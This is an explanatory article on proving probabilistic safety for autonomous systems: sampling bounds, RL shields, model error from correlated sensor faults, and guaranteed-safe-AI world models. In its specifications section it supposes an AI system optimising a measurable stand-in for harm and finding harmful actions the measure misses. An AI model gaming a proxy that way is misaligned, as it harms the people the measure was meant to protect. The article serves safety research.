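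Tests with a stated confidence level have the same problem. A plan with a risk just above 0.001 gets through 2,995 runs without a violation 5% of the time. If all 300 plans are like this, about 15 pass, and the planner chooses from those 15. To keep 95% confidence for all the plans at once, each test may have at most a 0.05/300 chance of passing a plan whose risk is above 0.001, which raises the number of clean runs per plan to 8,696. The car can test every plan in the same 8,696 sampled worlds, because the union bound holds even when the errors are correlated, but it still has to run 2.6 million simulations, one for each plan in each world.

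Choosing a plan first and testing it afterwards takes far fewer runs. The planner can compare the plans roughly, with 100 runs each, and then test only the winner with 2,995 fresh runs, for a total of about 33,000. The winner's first 100 runs cannot count towards the test, because the planner chose the plan for doing well in them. If the planner may test up to three plans in turn, each test needs 4,093 clean runs. Sound bounds need no correction for selection.

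### Shields that block by threshold

A shield sits between the component that chooses actions and the machine that carries them out. Many shields work with a learning agent, a program that improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common rule. The shield allows an action if the next h steps would be safe with probability at least 1 − θ, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. Könighofer and colleagues' shield always compares each action with the safest one.

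Neither rule sets a fixed limit on risk. If the safest available action has a violation probability of 0.3, both shields allow it. The agent also does not have to make the safest choices afterwards, and it can take a little extra risk at every step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a three-step task. The last step has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between an action with no immediate risk and one with a risk of 0.1. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to 0.19, and taking both brings it to 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can take the risky action in the second step only if it did not take the one in the first. A shield that uses only the current state cannot distinguish these two cases.

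A shield can instead keep track of the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield adds up how much each action has raised the lowest risk still achievable, and allows only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. However, it multiplies each increase by the probability of having reached that point, so the robot's overall risk can still exceed the limit. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot down one of two roads, each with a safe route and a shortcut that is certain to break the constraint, and the limit is 0.5. Taking the shortcut on either road adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it on both. A robot that always takes the shortcut then breaks the constraint every time.

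The same example proves that no shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one road has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, so an ideal shield would not intervene. But when the robot is on the first road, the shield cannot determine what the robot would have done on the second.

Counting every increase in risk in full fixes this problem. The mission's violation probability equals the lowest achievable risk at the start plus the total increase, averaged over all the ways the mission could go. If no single course of events can use more than the budget, the average cannot exceed it either. The drawback is that the shield becomes too cautious. The shortcut now counts as an increase of 1, so the shield blocks it on both roads.

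Heck and colleagues compromise by building a list of permitted choices from experience. They add a choice only if the worst policy the enlarged list allows is still within the limit. In the example, the robot may use the shortcut on whichever road comes first in the records, but not on the other. The shield may add choices between missions but not during one. Otherwise it could permit the shortcut on whichever road the robot was on, and both shortcuts would again be available. The method can need long records before it permits many choices.

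All of these shields require a model of the environment. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its shield from a calculated upper bound on the risk and proves that an agent trained with it is safe. The proof assumes that the probabilities relevant to safety are known. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model because it learns to estimate the risk, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

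### Shields that change the odds

Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield does not block actions. The agent's policy gives each action a probability, and the shield adjusts these probabilities with a ProbLog program that computes how likely each action is to be safe:

new probability = old probability × P(safe | action) / P(safe)

P(safe) is the average safety of the actions under the old policy. This is Bayes' rule with "safe" as the observation.

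Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is always at least as safe as the old one, but the improvement can be small. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions. It chooses the first, which is safe with probability 0.5, 90% of the time, and the second, which is safe with probability 0.99, 10% of the time. The average safety is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.549, so the risk is 0.451. After the adjustment, the policy still chooses the first action with probability 0.45 / 0.549 = 0.82, and the risk is 0.412. A shield that blocked every action with a risk above 0.05 would leave only the second action, with a risk of 0.01.

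In general, the risk falls by the variance of the actions' safety divided by their average safety, which in this example is 0.0216 / 0.549, or 0.039. The shield sets no limit on risk, because it changes nothing if all the actions are equally dangerous.

Changing the odds helps the agent learn. A shield that rejects actions usually has to round a sensor reading such as "fire ahead with probability 0.6" to yes or no, while Yang and colleagues' program uses the probability itself. The agent can also learn from the program how safe every action would have been, including those it did not try.

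Yang and colleagues tested the shield and a training penalty for unsafe policies together in three simple games. With noisy sensors, their agent committed 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and about 25% fewer than one with a rejecting shield. In a car-racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the readings did not include the car's inertia.

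Looking further ahead improves safety, but the computing time soon becomes too long. These are the results for a version of Pacman:

| Steps ahead | Sensor readings | Size of the compiled program | Time to evaluate | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27 s | Not reported |

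A machine that makes ten decisions a second could look at most two steps ahead at these speeds.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each of several agents its own shield. In one game, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 2 points to anyone who hunts it. A stag is worth 5 points to each hunter if both choose it, but a hunter who tries alone receives a penalty. Unshielded agents learned to hunt hares and earned 2 points. Agents with a shield against hunting hares always cooperated and earned 5.

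That result follows almost directly from the rule, since the shield left only one action. A version where the agents move around a grid is a better test. Two unshielded agents caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode, compared with 13 under a weak shield and 77 under a strong one. In groups of five, shielding some of the agents increased cooperation in the whole group, most strongly when the agents shared their neural networks. "Safety" in these games means following a rule about cooperation, so the results provide little evidence about preventing collisions. Chatterji and Acar point out that the shields make behaviour safer on average but do not guarantee that any particular step is safe.

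*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same adjustment to whole manoeuvres, called options. In the paper's experiments, an option is "drive to the next intersection" in one of four directions. An option's safety is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. Ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.99 give a safety of about 0.90, and a shield that looks only one step ahead would largely miss this accumulated risk. A model called a critic learns from experience to predict the option's safety, so the shield does not have to simulate the future during each decision.

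The experiments used two simulated city maps, with ten repetitions on each. On the larger map, the agent had to make a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. With a critic trained in advance, the agent committed almost no violations. With a critic that learned alongside it, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than the same agent without a shield. On the smaller map, the vehicle repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever the agent chose, so turning away at the last moment could fail. There, the agent committed 98% fewer violations with the pretrained critic than with Yang and colleagues' one-step shield, and 75% fewer with the critic that learned alongside it.

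Option shielding uses the same formula as the one-step shield, so it sets no risk limit either. Ascari and colleagues also supply the options in advance and assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise. Under those assumptions, the program always has correct information about whether the next cell contains a pedestrian. The experiments therefore show how well the critic predicts the consequences of random movement, but not how the shield performs when a camera misses a pedestrian.

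## From a bound on the program to a claim about the real system

After two silent readings at the crossing, exact inference gives a violation probability of 0.000087, and the car drives on. That figure relies on the two readings having independent errors. A parked van or low sun on the lens can break this assumption.

### A correct answer about the wrong program

Suppose glare blinds the detector on 4% of approaches, and a blinded detector stays silent for the whole approach. The single-reading error rates can still be 0.05 for a miss and 0.02 for a false alarm, provided that the rates without glare are 0.0104 and 0.0208. The corrected program draws the glare once, before the readings:

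```
glare      = sample(Bernoulli(0.04))
pedestrian = sample(Bernoulli(0.1))
for i = 1 to 2:
    seen   = sample(Bernoulli(0.9896 if pedestrian else 0.0208))
    report = seen and not glare
    observe(report == false)
hit = sample(Bernoulli(0.3 if pedestrian else 0))
return hit
```

Exact inference on the two programs gives these results:

| | Independent mistakes | With glare |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian once | 0.05 | 0.05 |
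| Detector misses a pedestrian twice | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
| Risk after one silent reading | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Risk after two silent readings | 0.000087 | 0.0014 |
| Risk after three silent readings | 0.0000044 | 0.0014 |

If the program includes glare, the calculated risk is still above the threshold of 0.001 after two or three silent readings. Without glare, each silent reading lowers the calculated risk further, and after three it is more than 300 times too low.

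Revealing the problem requires testing the detector on pairs of consecutive readings, because both programs predict the same error rates for single readings. In 100 recorded approaches to a known pedestrian, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian twice in a row on at least two approaches is 91% if there is glare and less than 3% if the mistakes are independent. The recordings must show where the pedestrians were, because in logs of the detector's output alone, neither reading reports a pedestrian on 86.8% of approaches with glare and 86.5% without, a difference that is easy to overlook.

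### Averaging over models or taking the worst

Engineers who suspect glare but aren't sure can treat the choice between the two programs as another random draw. If they give the glare program a probability of 0.1 and the independent one 0.9, the average risk after two silent readings is 0.00022, which is below the threshold, so the car drives on. The glare program would need a probability of about 0.7 for the average risk to exceed the threshold.

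If the engineers' probabilities are right, that average is the right number for a single crossing. But it doesn't show the risk shared across a fleet, which is a 10% chance that every car faces a risk of 0.0014 at every such crossing.

The alternative is to list the possible models without probabilities and use the highest risk among them. With only these two programs, that is 0.0014, so the car stops. The list can also be infinite, for example every program with the same single-reading error rates, however the mistakes depend on each other. In all of these programs, the detector misses a pedestrian twice with probability at most 0.05, and both readings at an empty crossing are silent with probability at least 0.96. The risk is therefore at most 0.0015 / 0.869, or about 0.0017. This bound covers glare, parked vans and any other shared cause that leaves those error rates unchanged, but a second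 silent reading does not lower it.

Data can shorten the list of candidate models. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied how to bound the probability of harm when the correct model is unknown, by using the most pessimistic model that is still plausible. The difficulty is to avoid discarding the correct model. If the data come from one of the listed models, then 1 divided by that model's posterior probability is a supermartingale, so its expected value never rises as data arrive. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. A check that keeps every model whose posterior is at least δ times its prior will keep the correct one with the same probability.

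At the crossing, the glare program has a prior of 0.1, so with δ = 0.05 the check may drop it once its posterior falls below 0.005. If the engineers record only whether the detector missed each pedestrian twice, reaching that threshold takes 81 pedestrians in a row without a double miss. The guarantee requires the correct model to be on the list. If nobody thought of glare, its prior is zero, and its posterior stays zero no matter how much data the engineers collect.

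### Learning the range from recordings

Engineers can also estimate the rate of double misses without identifying their cause. If the detector never misses twice in recordings of 103 pedestrians, the rate is at most 0.029 with 95% confidence. That keeps the risk after two silent readings just below 0.001, assuming the other numbers in the program are right. But the recordings have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, because recordings made under cloud provide no evidence about the rate in low sun.

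Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, apply this approach to machines that estimate their position from sensors, and add a test of whether the recordings still apply. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into tiles, record the estimator's output many times in each tile, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each output. The intervals define a whole set of models.
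2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that any model in the set allows.
3. Collect new data where the machine will operate, and calculate the posterior probability that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers. Using 200 recordings in each of 576 tiles, the method proved that the agent would succeed with a probability of at least 0.69 from the farthest starting point. The agent succeeded in every run recorded in unchanged conditions, so the bound was sound but very loose. Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they lower the success probability that the model checker can prove.

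The third step separated familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones. With fresh data from the original environment, the posterior probability of a match was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where a constant bias distorted the estimates, that probability was zero, and the agent's actual success rate ranged from 3% to 51%. Peper and colleagues left out environments with milder biases because they could not classify them with confidence, and a slight change in the light is more like those excluded cases.

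Two details limit the method's usefulness for rare violations. The reported match is the median over all tiles, so almost half of them can fit badly without changing it. The published algorithm also calculates intervals only for outputs that appear in a tile's recordings. An error with probability 0.005 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 recordings, in which case the set of models omits it.

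### Monitoring assumptions while the machine runs

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a self-driving system include monitors that check whether the assumptions of its world model still hold, and that it switch to a backup when an assumption fails. At the crossing, a monitor could look for an overexposed image and brake the car if it finds one. If it detects 90% of glare, the risk after two silent readings and no glare warning is 0.00015, which is well below the threshold, but monitors cover only the assumptions that somebody has listed.

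Some assumptions concern a quantity that the machine can measure as it goes. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, one example is a train that must stop before a point e. It may accelerate for the next T seconds only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where x is its position, v its speed, A its acceleration and B its braking rate. The left-hand side is the point where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for one cycle and then braked. At 20 metres per second, with A = 1, B = 1 and T = 1, it needs 241 metres. If worn brakes might deliver only half the expected rate, the rule has to allow 462 metres.

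The proof made in advance covers every correct bound on the unknown quantity, so the train can start with a cautious bound and tighten it as it measures its own motion. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements needs a margin of

z × σ / √n

where z depends on the permitted chance of error and is 5.6 for one in 100 million. With σ = 0.2 metres per second squared, a single measurement needs a margin of 1.12 and the average of 25 needs 0.22.

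Every new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, and the paper proves that the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus that budget. Once the budget is gone, the train keeps its existing bounds. To prevent cherry-picking, the component that decides which measurements to combine has no access to their values, and no measurement counts in more than one control cycle.

The experiments covered trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another. During training, unshielded agents averaged between 94 and 987 crashes, depending on the task, while shielded agents never crashed. Updating the shield's bounds from measurements also made it less restrictive. In a task where a train carries goods over a hill, the agent scored 7.0 with the adaptive shield, 5.5 with a shield that kept its first cautious bounds, and 8.3 with no shield.

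The theorem holds only in environments that fit the model, as the simulated ones did. A constant bias in the train's accelerometer would violate the model's assumptions, as glare does in the crossing check, so the proof would no longer apply. Averaging 25 measurements would shrink the margin to a fifth of its size but would not reduce the bias.

### Combining guarantees for parts of a system

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, lets engineers use what a manufacturer may already know about a sensor instead of testing it again in simulation. Each component has a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in the proof checker Lean, a set of simulations, or a stated assumption such as the manufacturer's accuracy figure. ScenicProver combines the contracts with the union bound, so the bounds on their failure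 probabilities add up.

In their braking example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%. The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. These are the proved lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour after eight hours of simulation:

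| System | Scenes covered by proof | ScenicProver | Testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% |

The confidence level is 99.8% for braking and 99.9% for the drone. ScenicProver reached a better bound for the braking system in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. Neither result would satisfy a risk threshold of 0.001. The drone's risk could still be 0.0019, and more simulation could not bring the braking system to the threshold, because the argument assumes only that full braking works with probability 0.99 and the union bound cannot give a combined probability above that of the weakest part.

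Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between it and the real system for future work. The contracts make that gap easier to examine because each unproved assumption appears by name in the final argument. Engineers can test "the laser is accurate without rain or snow" on a real road. If low sun also disturbs the laser, they can learn from that test that the proof for 35% of the scenes has failed.

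### Putting a number on model error

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for a model that might be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten decisions a second, the factor is 0.37. A model that is right 99.99% of the time therefore supports almost no claim about a longer trip. Keeping the factor above 0.999 over the same 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in ten million.

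The rule is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation, though many are harmless. It also holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε is only the average frequency of errors, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

Establishing ε is harder. Certifying an ε of one in ten million takes about 30 million independent steps without an error, the same number as for simulated runs. At ten steps a second, that is about 35 days of continuous driving, and someone must be able to recognise every error. Successive steps on a real road are also far from independent.

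He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, add the errors up instead. They show that the real failure rate is at most the sum of four terms:

- the failure rate measured in simulation
- the sampling error of that measurement
- the effect of differences between the simulated machine and the real one
- the effect of differences between the simulated environment and the real one

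They want developers to prove that this sum is below a threshold and then to keep lowering the threshold. Their example thresholds are one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft and one in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. They consider it impractical to prove that a self-driving car will never crash, and they don't trust simulation alone because nothing bounds the last two terms. They plan to formally verify the scenarios they can and to estimate the risk in the rest by sampling.

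He and colleagues also criticise methods that need an explicit model of the environment, such as a table of transition probabilities. Stretching such a model to cover every rare case makes it so conservative that the resulting bound means little. They prefer generative models trained on real data, which only have to produce realistic scenarios. These models may well produce more realistic traffic, but they make the fourth term harder to bound because a trained network's assumptions are not explicit.

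At the crossing, the fourth term is 0.0013, fifteen times the calculated risk of 0.000087. It is easy to calculate only because the glare is known. He and colleagues suggest estimating the term by comparing how often scenarios occur in reality and in simulation, and they acknowledge that this is difficult when scenarios have many variables. The comparison is hardest for the rare scenarios that matter most, because few recordings of them exist. Their article sets out a research plan and does not estimate the term for a real system.

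### Probabilistic programs as world models for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of check from cars and drones to advanced AI in general, and describe probabilistic programs as a promising way to write the world model.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. People can write the model by hand for an aircraft controller, but this may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so the paper suggests that language models write the programs. Such programs would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

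Supporters of the proposal first argue that testing is weak. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Supporters also value programs because people can read them. In the first crossing program, the assumption of independence is in a particular line, where a reviewer can question it, whereas a neural network trained on crossings might contain the same assumption without any line that states it.

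Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for programs written by language models. Readable code is of limited help here, because the fault in the crossing program is a missing line. A language model asked to describe the crossing could easily write the two readings as independent, and a reviewer would have to think of glare unprompted. One safeguard in the paper is to check whether a language model that generates many candidate programs gives enough probability to models scientists have already proposed. This would catch the omission only if someone had published a model that included glare.

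David Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, when the paper appeared. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere" and shows its funding as open. The programme's teams include specialists in category theory (a branch of mathematics useful for fitting models together), formal verification and the integration of AI into society.

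### Objections and replies

A world model for most tasks has to include people, and nobody can write an accurate program for a person. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can model people's choices as nondeterministic and require the system to be safe whatever people choose. The aircraft experiment in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* used this approach on a small scale. The other aircraft either followed the collision-avoidance rules or might do anything within its physical limits, and the agent assumed the worst until it had evidence that the other aircraft was following the rules. This works when aircraft have plenty of room, but on a road the worst case would rule out every plan. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion is another assumption that can be wrong.

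A broader version of the objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The paper replies that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to people who prefer testing, but it does not make a particular certificate more believable. The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. However, those models might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

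Very low failure rates usually come from multiplying the rates of redundant parts, but a shared cause such as glare can make the result far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation, though they state that it requires independence and ask for world models that err on the side of caution. At the crossing, the cautious estimate for a double miss is the same as for a single miss, so redundancy doesn't lower it. A lower estimate would require data on how often the parts fail together, which are scarce because such failures are rare.

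**Specifications.** "Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify than "hit nobody", which can be written as a condition on positions, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A measurable stand-in for harm may work until an AI system optimises for it and finds harmful actions that the measure misses. The paper recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system where possible. A collision, for example, is simple to define, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI systems could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two candidates give different results. The difficulty of specification is therefore a fairly weak objection for vehicles and robots, but for a general-purpose assistant it is probably the hardest part of the proposal, and better inference would not solve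 it.

### Cheaper proofs

Certificates have long taken a lot of work because specialists had to write the proofs. AI systems that can prove difficult theorems are changing that. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand. For the drone, a system of similar complexity, the coding assistant Claude Code produced the proofs in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the assistant, because ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved and Lean checks the proof.

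Conventional automation helps too. Software completed 27 of the 32 proofs needed for the case studies in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* with little or no human guidance. An experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour.

ScenicProver can translate a component into Lean only if it has no loops and is built from arithmetic and a few simple functions, so a neural network in the car has to be tested or covered by an assumption. Inference also remains hard in the worst case, and some true bounds may have no proof short enough to find. For many practical systems, though, the effort of writing a proof is becoming a poor reason to go without one.

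None of this reduces model error. An AI system could prove in Lean that the first crossing program has a violation probability below 0.0001 after two silent readings. The proof would be valid, but the car would still be about 16 times more likely to hit someone than the program predicts. AI can help in other ways, such as by suggesting causes the engineers overlooked or writing rival programs to include in the check. If a list of possible causes had included low sun, the engineers would have had a reason to record pedestrians at dusk, and about a hundred of those recordings would probably have exposed the fault.
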